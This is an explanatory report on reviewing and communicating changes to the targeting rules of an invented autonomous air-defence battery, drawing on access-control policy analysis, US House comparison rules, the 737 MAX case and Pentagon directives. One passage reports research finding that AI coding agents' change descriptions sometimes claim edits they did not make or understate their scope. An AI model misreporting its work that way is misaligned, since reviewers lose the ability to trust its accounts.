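The software then passes the last two formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. For "newly allowed", it might return a score of 0.91 and a distance of 310 metres. For "newly forbidden", it proves that none exist, since any track that meets the old limits also meets the new ones. Version 42 therefore only loosens the rules, and the software can fill in that field of the change record without relying on the editor. If both formulas had solutions, the change would loosen some rules and tighten others, and a commander with authority only to tighten could not approve it.

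Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, use the same pair of formulas to compare rules about who may read or change files in a cloud service. They also found that the examples a solver chooses can be a poor guide to the whole difference. A solver stops at any values that work, such as a score of 0.9437 eight kilometres from the nearest site. Vatsa and colleagues gave an AI model 1,000 solver-generated examples from each policy and asked it to describe everything the policy allowed. Its descriptions had an average overlap of 0.32 with what the policy actually allowed, where 1 is a perfect match. With examples drawn from a complete description of the allowed requests, the overlap was 0.89. For the battery, the software should divide the newly allowed tracks into groups, as in the table of three cases, and find the lowest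 score and shortest distance in each.

Most of the working tools come from access control, where a request to open a file takes the place of a track. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented an early one called Margrave. In the paper's main example, a university wants to give teaching assistants some of the faculty's powers over grades, and a careless editor gives them too many. Margrave compared the old and new policies and listed eight combinations that only the new one permitted. Four involved final grades, which the assistants were never meant to control. An administrator could spot the mistake from the list without having written a rule against it. Commanders need the same ability, because nobody can write down in advance everything that a change to a weapon's rules should not do.

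Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the access rules of a real program for managing academic conferences. The rules had 50 yes-or-no variables, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds once both were loaded. But Margrave covered only part of the standard policy language, and it printed its results as rows of ones and zeros, which its makers acknowledged were not ready for end users. It also relied on yes-or-no variables, so the battery's scores would have to be converted into bands, such as "0.90 to 0.95".

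Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs similar checks millions of times a day. Its tool Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, turns customers' policies into formulas and gives them to several solvers at once. It answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It reported whether one policy was more permissive than another, but at that time it gave no example of a request the two treated differently. It returned "unknown" if the solvers ran out of time or the policy contained something it could not handle. Review software for a weapon should block any change that gets this result, because otherwise an editor could avoid the check by writing rules too complicated to analyse.

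Rules can also interact across files. A storage owner's policy may admit another company's account, while that company's own policy decides which of its staff can use the access. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, explain that checking the policies separately and combining the answers can give the wrong result. They built a tool that analyses policies together, and it handled 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds each. A team at Amazon uses it before applying organisation-wide changes, to check that they don't grant access nobody should gain or remove access that applications still need. The battery's formula likewise has to include the protected-site list, the class definitions and the defaults. If someone deletes a clinic from the list, the solver can then return a track right beside it.

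A solver proves facts about a formula, so the proof is useful only if the formula matches the software that makes the decisions. Barnett and colleagues tested about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and their formula agreed with Amazon's real engine on all of them. A separate program, written from Amazon's public documentation, gave different results for some combinations, and these mismatches exposed two gaps that led Amazon to revise the documentation. The invented battery's interpretation note, which explains how the software measures distance, should be tested the same way.

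*Cedar* (2024) describes a policy language that AWS designed for analysis. The language leaves out features that solvers cannot handle reliably, which allowed its designers to prove that the solver will find any difference between two policies and never report a false one. Checking a rewritten policy in three sample applications took between 45 and 134 milliseconds. AWS released the analysis software publicly in 2025, though the accompanying command-line tool is a demonstration for others to build on. According to its records, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, accepted Cedar at its "Sandbox" level that October.

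In Cedar, a rule that forbids something always overrides one that permits it, whatever their order, so moving a line as the invented engineer did would have no effect. But a prohibition can override more than its author intended. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service whose developers split one long rule into three shorter ones. The comparison shows that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive, because a general ban on opening private photos also stops owners from opening their own. At the battery, a general ban on firing near protected sites would also override the self-defence rule, unless the drafter wrote the exception into the ban.

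The same software can enforce fixed limits. *AutoCedar* (2026) derives a fixed target from human-reviewed documents before an AI model starts writing Cedar policies. If a policy goes beyond a limit, the solver returns a request that breaks that limit. For the battery, lawyers could approve a few outer limits once, such as "never offer an unidentified track" or "never within 200 metres of a hospital". The software would then reject any version that crosses them, even if its notice looks good.

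### Replaying recorded encounters

A solver can find what might happen under a new version, but not how often. For that, staff can replay recorded encounters under both versions and count the decisions that flip. The invented change record reported such a test for the lower score. If staff run the same 2,000 tracks through both complete versions, they might get this result:

| Why the decision flipped (invented) | Tracks | Armed drones | Others |
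|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0.90 to below 0.95, no site within 500 m | 54 | 47 | 7 unarmed drones |
| Score of 0.95 or more, site 300 to 500 m away | 14 | 14 | None |
| Lower score and nearer site | 6 | 4 | 2 light aircraft |
| Total | 74 | 65 | 9 |

In all 74 cases, version 41 holds fire and version 42 offers the track to the operator. Suppose both light aircraft were landing at an airstrip beside the clinic. Six tracks are too few to estimate an error rate, but the commander would have reason to ask how many aircraft use the airstrip and whether it belongs on the protected-site list.

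The count depends on how the replay compares decisions, because a track's score changes as it approaches. If the score reaches 0.92 at three kilometres and 0.96 at two, both versions offer the track to the operator, but version 42 does so earlier and leaves the pilot less time to turn away. The software therefore has to compare decisions moment by moment and report earlier offers separately. Once the decisions differ, the recording no longer reliably shows what would have happened, because a shot would have changed everything that followed. The recording also cannot show whether the operator would have confirmed the shot.

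*Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), a survey, describes P-DIFF, a program that infers changes to access rules from logs of who was granted or denied access. It detected between 86% and 100% of changes, with an average precision of 89%, so roughly one in nine of its reports was wrong. Such a program could detect a changed default even if the rule file stayed the same, but only after the change had affected some decisions, whereas replay gives warning beforehand.

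Neither a solver nor a replay can fully check the classifier. The formulas include the classifier's score only as a number between 0 and 1, so the solver can't determine which aircraft would receive 0.92. Including the classifier would mean adding its millions of learned numbers to the formula, along with a logical definition of what a medical drone looks like on radar, which nobody has. A replay runs the real classifier, but only on aircraft that someone has recorded, as with the tests of a retrained model.

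### How well people and AI models read changes

Vatsa and colleagues also tested how well people understand policy changes. They gave 41 software engineers and graduate students two cloud policies that were written differently but allowed the same requests.

| Correct answers out of 41 | Raw text | Computed summary |
|---|---|---|
| The change adds no access | 18 | 39 |
| The change removes no access | 16 | 38 |

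Most participants who read the raw text therefore saw changes in access that did not exist. Reviewers who get many such false alarms may start to approve real changes without checking them. Participants also missed real dangers in another task, where they read a single policy in which several narrow rules surrounded a broad one that opened every storage area in the account. With the raw text, 16 of the 41 did not identify the full extent of the access, and 12 could not name any exposed location outside the intended area. Everyone identified the full extent correctly with the summary.

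All the participants saw the raw text first, so some of the improvement came from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the number of correct answers on the first question to about 30, well short of 39. The study covered only two scenarios. Its participants had some experience with cloud policies, so a lawyer who doesn't write code would probably find the raw text harder than they did.

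Software teams increasingly let AI models write the description of a change, and armed forces may want to do the same for their change notices. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 changes that AI coding agents had submitted to public software projects. A scoring program flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as poor matches for the code. The rate varied from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. If the invented battery's rules changed 300 times in its life, a 1.7% rate would mean about five misleading notices.

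That figure is uncertain because, in a sample the researchers checked by hand, the program found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions themselves. Of these, 45% described changes the agent had not made, and 22% understated the scope of the change. With the first error, a notice about a weapon could list a safeguard that isn't in the file. With the second, it could include the lower score but omit the shorter distance.

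Reviewers accepted 115 of the 406 flagged changes. Copilot made 234 of the flagged changes, and nearly all of those were rejected. For the other four agents, reviewers accepted 107 of 172, or 62%. Some of the accepted changes may have been good code with a bad description, but it seems that a misleading description often does not stop a change from being accepted.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that agents' descriptions were generally coherent with their edits, and on average slightly closer to the code than people's descriptions were. It measured this with models that score how similar two texts are in meaning. Such scores may miss the errors that matter most here, since "shortens the distance to 300 metres" and "lengthens the distance to 300 metres" differ by only one word. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model as a detector, only 8%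 of its alarms were correct. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing single edits but worse at summarising a change made of several. Version 42 contains several edits, and its most worrying effect comes from their combination.

An AI model can also explain a policy fluently without being able to apply it. Vatsa and colleagues asked reasoning models whether policies would allow each of 20 requests, half of which the policies did allow. The models were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models dated from 2025 and included Grok 3, and current ones may do much better. But a force can avoid relying on this ability by having software compute the difference between the old and new rules and using the AI model only to simplify the result.

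Vatsa and colleagues built such a system. Their software computes an exact pattern for the newly allowed requests, has an AI model shorten it, and measures how much the two patterns overlap. Of 340 shortened patterns, 298 matched exactly and 25 had no overlap. If the overlap is below a limit that the user sets, the reader gets the long, exact pattern instead. For high-stakes reviews, Vatsa and colleagues recommend accepting only perfect matches. The AI model's mistakes then make the result harder to read but not wrong, at least for names up to the length the software checks. The software can compare the two patterns because both are in a formal notation. It can't check an ordinary English paragraph this way, so a notice for commanders needs another safeguard.

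### How the US House compares texts

Legislators have long had to review changes that are hard to follow as written. A bill might consist of the instruction to strike "500" and insert "300", which means little without the law it amends. Under the Ramseyer Rule, a committee of the US House of Representatives that reports such a bill must show what the bill would remove from the law and add to it. The committee can use struck-through type and italics, parallel columns or similar devices, according to USLegal's *Ramseyer Rule Law and Legal Definition*.

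Committees often rewrite bills, so a comparison of existing law with the original bill can be out of date by the time they report. In 1961 the U.S. House began requiring committees to compare the law with their amended text instead. The House has not always enforced this rule strictly, and its *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 4* records that Speakers have rejected objections to reports that "substantially complied" with it. Software at the battery can be stricter and reject any file with an incomplete comparison.

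A bill can change again between the committee's report and the vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House* explains that the text the Rules Committee prepares for the floor sometimes contains significant revisions. Slides from GPO (2018), the government's printer, describe a newer rule, clause 12 of Rule XXI, which requires the House to publish the differences between the text the committee reported and the text the House is about to consider. A headquarters has the same problem if an engineer corrects version 42 after the lawyer has approved it. The lawyer then needs a new comparison between the approved version and the one the commander is about to sign.

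Clause 12 also called for searchable comparisons between bills and current law by the end of 2017, according to Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*. The Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives hired two existing suppliers to extend the tools the House's drafting lawyers already used. House staff can now produce comparisons themselves with software called the Comparative Print Suite.

These comparisons have no legal force. The House Rules Committee Democrats' *Comparative Print*, for example, shows the chamber's rules for two successive Congresses side by side. According to a disclaimer at the top, a computer generated the document, nobody has reviewed it for accuracy, and readers should not treat it as authoritative. Congress can accept that because its members vote on the bill itself, which its lawyers can read. Most of the officers who sign version 42 will read only the change notice,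 so the battery should refuse to load the file if the two disagree.

### When the screen and the signed file differ

An accurate notice does not protect against an attacker who can change what the officer sees. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described an attack called Trojan Source. Text files can contain invisible characters that make a screen display some words from right to left, as Arabic and Hebrew require. An attacker can use these characters to make a reviewer see parts of a program in a different order from the one the computer reads. A line that looks like a working safety check may be a comment, which the computer ignores.

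Look-alike letters can also deceive a reviewer. Suppose someone replaces the "a" in the invented battery's `min_distance_m` with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. The screen still shows a distance of 500 metres, but the software does not recognise the setting and may apply a default instead. The officers' signatures would be valid, because they cover the characters actually in the file. Rule files need only unaccented English letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, so the software can easily block both tricks by rejecting any file that contains other characters.

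In February 2025, thieves used a false display to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had tampered with the website where the approvers reviewed transactions. The approvers saw a routine transfer and provided genuine signatures, but what they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Requiring several signatures did not help because the approvers all relied on the same website. Approval by three officers would have the same weakness if they all read version 42 of the rules on the same headquarters server.

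One remedy is to generate the notice from the file using fixed templates. Each setting has a sentence with blanks, much like the SPECIFY rules in the Sanremo menu, and the software fills in the old and new values. Lawyers approve the sentences once, so nobody can later soften the wording for a particular change. If a change has no template, the software should block the change until someone has written and approved one. Templates describe settings one by one, so the notice should also include the examples from the behavioural diff.

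Each officer should have a second display, on the separate device that holds the signing key. That device generates the notice from the exact file it is about to sign. If the headquarters computer shows 500 metres and the device shows 300, the officer knows that something is wrong. The two displays should run software from different suppliers, because an attacker who altered a shared program could falsify both.

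Finally, the officers should sign the notice and the configuration together, along with the units and times that the signature already covers:

```
signed_hash = H(manifest || notice || units and area || start and expiry)
```

Before loading version 42, the battery regenerates the notice from the file and compares it with the signed one. If they differ by a single character, it keeps version 41. An investigator can later read the exact words the officer signed, so the officer can't claim to have approved a different notice, and headquarters can't quietly replace it with a clearer one after an accident.

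The device could also prompt the officer to type the new distance before signing, which would catch someone who approves changes without looking. But typing "300" would not show that the officer had thought about the clinic.

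## Who must be told of a change, and when

The gunners on the next shift, a neighbouring unit's drone pilots and the engineers who tested the weapon don't sign version 42, so they won't know about it unless someone tells them. In the invented change record, the task force commander approves the new limits at 16:20 on 10 March and they take effect at 06:00 the next morning, which leaves 13 hours and 40 minutes to tell everyone who didn't sign.

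Some of these people must be able to stop the change, so headquarters has to consult them before approving it. Others can't stop it but will have to act differently once it takes effect, so they need notice beforehand. An operator who expects the battery to hold fire within 500 metres of the clinic could mistake a target offered at 350 metres for a software fault. Headquarters also needs an acknowledgement from each operator, because someone on leave won't see the notice. Bodies that oversee the force can usually wait for a report afterwards.

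An acknowledgement is better evidence if it contains something the recipient had to work out than if it shows only that someone pressed a button marked "read". Radio operators read important messages back to the sender for this reason. The invented battery could show each operator a track from the behavioural diff, with a score of 0.97 and a site 350 metres away, and ask whether version 42 would offer the track as a target.

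### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX airliner larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, engineers added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The original version could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. It worked at high speed and required signals of both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force.

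In 2016 engineers extended MCAS to low speeds. They raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original, and removed the g-force condition. MCAS then relied on a single angle sensor and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. In a rule file, the same edit would raise one number and delete one line.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2020 that flight test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, knew about the change. Key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change.

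In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA's training specialists to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, because it operated far outside normal flight. They agreed, thinking of the earlier, weaker version. That November he found in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed, and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Two months later he reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report. Prosecutors charged him with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

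On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed off Indonesia. About a week later Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how to stop unwanted nose-down movement, but it did not name MCAS until a further message a few days afterwards. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew had switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the bulletin directed, but then could not move the stabiliser by hand.

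In September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff. The staff blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight. They found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, while the company's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing also learned in 2017 that the alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

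Boeing and the FAA both said that the certification complied with the rules. The committee's staff took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command.

The FAA's training specialists had made a decision that depended on the old limit, and nothing in the process prompted them to review it when the limit changed. A change record can help by listing the decisions that depend on each setting. In the invented force, the debris estimate, the legal advice and the operators' training course might all be based on a distance of 500 metres. When someone proposes 300, the software notifies the person responsible for each of these decisions and blocks the new file until all of them have confirmed or revised their work. This works only if people record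 the dependencies when they make the decisions.

### The recipients and the legal basis for telling them

The law of armed conflict gives several of these people a role but does not expressly require anyone to tell them when a setting is edited. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. Its Article 36 requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to such reviews includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. Removing human confirmation from the invented battery would probably count as such a modification. Lowering its confidence threshold by 0.05 probably would not, although a long series of such reductions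 could.

Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders at the appropriate level. It leaves open whether a commander must consult one about each change. Under Article 87, commanders must prevent and report breaches of the law and make sure the people under their command know their obligations. A commander who believes the no-fire distance is still 500 metres would struggle to carry out these duties for a shot taken 350 metres from a clinic.

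The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons and provides legal advisers under its own policies. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive on how the armed forces design, test, approve and use them.

The table applies these sources to a change like version 42. "Inferred" means the source gives the recipient a duty that is hard to perform without the notice. "Proposal" means no source cited here requires the notice.

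| Recipient | What the recipient needs | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employing commander | The change record, the behavioural diff and a chance to object | Before approval, with acknowledgement before loading | Inferred from Article 87 and the directive's duties on commanders |
| Operators | A short notice with examples of newly offered targets | Before their first shift under the new version, with acknowledgement | Inferred from the directive's rules on training and displays; individual acknowledgement is a proposal |
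| Legal adviser | The diff, reasons, test results and any earlier advice that relied on the old values | Before approval | Inferred from Article 82; mandatory advice on every loosening is a proposal |
| Authority that issued the rules | A request to loosen them, or a report that a commander has tightened them | Before loosening; as soon as practicable after tightening | Sanremo handbook; US standing rules for the report |
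| Weapons reviewers and testers | The old and new manifests, and whether the new values are within the range they tested | Before loading if outside that range, otherwise in a periodic summary | Article 36 and the directive for modifications; applying them to settings is an interpretation |
| Neighbouring and allied units | The area, the times and how to keep their own aircraft safe | Before the change takes effect | Proposal |
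| Inspectors | The record's hash at once, and its contents on request | When the log receives the record | Proposal |
| Legislature | Totals of loosened rules and urgent changes, with the reasons | Periodically | Proposal; US law covers only changes of policy, autonomous weapon approvals and deployments, and waivers |

Neighbouring units may be the most at risk from a change, although they have the weakest legal claim to be told of it. Suppose an allied unit flies supply drones past the clinic, and the invented classifier gives them a score of 0.92 for "armed drone". Under version 41 the system ignores them, but under version 42 it presents them to the operator as targets. If the ally were told of the change, it could reroute the drones or send flight plans.

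Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June whether it had briefed allies and partners on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often. He warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, and that an adversary might provoke such an accident for that purpose.

Units also need procedures for handling the notices they receive. An article about AI targeting on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

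### Which changes need new tests or a new review

Under the directive, the invented battery is a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator decides on each target. After such a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any change to the system must go through "appropriate" testing to make sure critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides what testing is appropriate. The armed services must also conduct a legal review when they intend to modify a weapon.

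The directive does not expressly state whether editing a setting is a change to the system. One passage supports treating it as one: each "new or revised operating state" needs further testing if the test director orders it. The glossary defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, and a no-fire distance could fit that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites machine learning as one thing that can change the operating state and so require new tests. On a narrower reading, a commander's choice of 300 metres requires no new tests if testers have already covered distances from 200 to 600 metres.

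Some autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, face an additional review. Three senior officials must approve them before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no numerical test for how large the difference must be. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or agency asks.

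Even a drastic edit could escape that review. If a later rule file removed human confirmation from the invented battery and left the operator only a button to stop a shot, the battery would become an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The directive exempts such weapons from senior review if they defend a staffed installation against sudden or mass attacks by firing at equipment, such as incoming drones. The requirements for testing and legal review would still apply, and Pentagon guidance is supposed to require staff to document why a weapon is exempt. But the senior officials might never learn that a person no longer confirmed each shot.

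Operators have a somewhat better claim to information. Their displays must be understandable and give "transparent feedback on system status", and the services must train them and review that training periodically. A designer could meet the display requirement by keeping the current distance and confidence limits on the screen. An attentive operator would then know what the limits are, but not that someone had changed them overnight.

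*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That definition would make it harder to argue that a new version of the software is routine maintenance.

Outsiders can't check how the Pentagon applies the current wording. A spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, 2023). The department has shared little since, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so there is no public count of weapons that went back for review after a software change.

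### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One of the memorandum's aims is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Five months earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets that instruction as a sign that earlier restraints were up for reassessment. In his letter, Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops.

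The rewrite was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The deadline was 3 September, but public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met it. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the schedule for a new military command for drones and robots but did not mention a revised directive. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

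A smaller rewrite did become public, but its change notice was poor. On 28 September Hegseth issued a five-page memo to speed up the purchase and use of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that a "corrected copy" dated 5 November had a footnote identifying the paragraphs from which the Pentagon had removed references to a certain deputy general counsel. In practice, the correction meant that staff had to send completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office, rather than to the deputy general counsel.

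The footnote, as Vincent describes it, works like a text diff. It shows where words were deleted, but a reader has to compare the two memos to learn where to send a review. It also gives no reason for the change, and Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately answer when Vincent asked for one. A better notice would have told staff where to send new reviews and what to do with any already sent to the old address.

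### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) sets out the notification duties on autonomous weapons that Congress has added, one in each of three successive annual defence acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, describing the change and giving the reasons for it. If the Pentagon had signed a new text on the September deadline, the briefing would have been due by 3 October. The briefing can be private, so the committees may know more about the rewrite than the public does.

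The act for 2025 requires annual reports, through 31 December 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons under the directive, including systems that received a waiver from its review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

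None of these duties appears to cover version 42. Editing the invented battery's rule file does not change the directive, so the briefing requirement does not apply. The battery is semi-autonomous, so it would not belong in a report on lethal autonomous weapons, and it needs no senior review that someone could waive. Much the same would be true of an autonomous weapon that already had approval. The annual report might list its deployment, but Congress would have to be told of a lower confidence threshold only if Pentagon officials first decided that the change required a new approval or a waiver.

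A waiver can also remain in effect after Congress's information about it is out of date. Basumallik and colleagues recommend notifying Congress again when the Pentagon extends a waiver beyond its expected duration, and updating it regularly on waivers with no end date. They warn that the annual reports may not include waivers from earlier years.

Proposals for the 2027 act would go further. The Senate's bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the responsible commanders and operators. With incident reports, Congress would learn about a bad setting only after an accident.

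### Delay, leaks and too many notices

Commanders may object that people will die while a change waits for approval. Pentagon leaders take this view of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth's September memo requires officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. The memo also orders a single approval process that would cut the time for clearing tested software from months to days or weeks. The November version requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

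A fair record would state the downside of refusing a request, as paper requests already had to, and also the risk of approving it, such as the nine misidentified aircraft in the invented replay. If officials record only the downside of refusing, a lawyer who asks for another day to check the clinic's airstrip creates an entry in the log, but one who approves at once does not.

Delay is a stronger objection to approvals than to notices. A battery can send a notice in seconds, and the operators on shift can answer in a minute or two. Headquarters can reduce the remaining delay by matching the procedure to the effect of the change, as in this invented scheme:

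| Effect of the change | Who approves | Who hears about it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Alters no decision | Engineer | Everyone concerned, in a weekly summary |
| Only tightens the rules | Battery commander | Operators and neighbours at once; issuing authority as soon as practicable |
| Loosens them within a pre-approved range | Named duty officer | Operators before loading; legal adviser the same day |
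| Loosens them beyond that range | Task force commander, after legal review | All direct recipients before it takes effect |
| Urgent loosening beyond that range | Task force commander, by radio | Operators at once; the rest within six hours; expires after 12 hours |

Operators and neighbours also need to be told when a rule is tightened. If the battery commander raises the confidence threshold to 0.97, the battery stops offering some real armed drones, and the depot's guards may have to rely on other defences.

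The software should choose the row, because editors have an interest in picking an easy one. When Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the manual, it relied on its own description of the function as irrelevant to normal flying. A solver can't classify a retrained model, so the software should treat the retraining as a loosening until a replay gives reason to think otherwise.

A pre-approved range lets lawyers and commanders do most of the review at a quieter time. Suppose they accept any confidence from 0.92 to 0.97 combined with any distance from 350 to 600 metres. A track that qualifies at any point in the range also qualifies at the loosest combination, 0.92 and 350 metres, so they can concentrate on that one to see what the range permits. To see which armed drones the battery might miss, they examine the strictest combination, 0.97 and 600 metres. Version 42 is outside this range on both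 settings and would need the full procedure.

The range must have fixed limits. If the scheme let a duty officer make any change of up to 5%, ten successive cuts would reduce the distance from 500 metres to 299 without a full review. The software should therefore compare each new file with both the previous version and the last version that went through a full review.

Officers can defeat the automatic expiry of an urgent change by renewing it every 12 hours. The scheme could allow one renewal and then require the full procedure. Expiry also needs its own notice. If the distance returns to 500 metres during a raid, operators used to 300 will suddenly stop receiving some targets. An hour's warning would give the commander time to request an extension or move another battery.

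Notices can also leak. An enemy who learned that the invented battery held fire within 300 metres of the clinic could send drones along that route, and one who knew the confidence threshold could try to disguise drones to score just below it. The danger grows as more people have the figures, but most recipients don't need them. An allied unit can receive a map of the area, the hours and an instruction to file flight plans. An inspector can receive only the hash. Legislators can receive an unclassified summary with a secret annex, as section 1061 already allows for waivers. The operators do need the exact limits, because they have to notice when the battery behaves wrongly. An enemy might capture one of them or their equipment, but withholding the limits from them would be worse.

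A notice is also useless if nobody takes it in. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew landing at San Francisco at night mistook a taxiway for their runway and descended towards four airliners waiting there before climbing away. The parallel runway was closed and dark, which contributed to the confusion. The crew had received notice of the closure on page 8 of a 27-page package. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the presentation did not convey how important the information was. Hospitals have a similar problem with the drug safety alerts in prescribing software. In a 2006 research review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

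A legal adviser could easily receive too many notices to read carefully. Suppose a force has 40 batteries, and each receives one new list, model or setting a week. At ten minutes per notice, the adviser would spend almost seven hours a week reading. If only one change in 20 loosens the rules, the software can send those two notices in full each week and summarize the other 38. Each full notice should begin with what the battery is newly allowed to attack, because that is the most important part for the adviser to see.

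A fault in the filter could put a dangerous change in the summary, so the adviser should open a few summary items at random each month and check that the software classified them correctly. The manifest should also include the filter's settings. Otherwise, someone could hide a change from the adviser by editing the rule that decides which notices to send.

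## Establishing which rules were in force during an incident

A change record shows which rules a weapon should have been applying at a given moment, but the weapon may have been applying different ones. It can miss an update or load only part of it, and the program it receives can differ from the one reviewers read. An investigator therefore also needs evidence from the weapon itself.

### A Patriot battery without its codes

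On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which identified eight groups of contributory factors. Two of the board's findings concern what the battery's computer held.

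The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to base. The board concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

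The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following those rules. The board found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

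The other finding is that nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery, although all coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted identification code. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board believed this might have made the codes harder to obtain.

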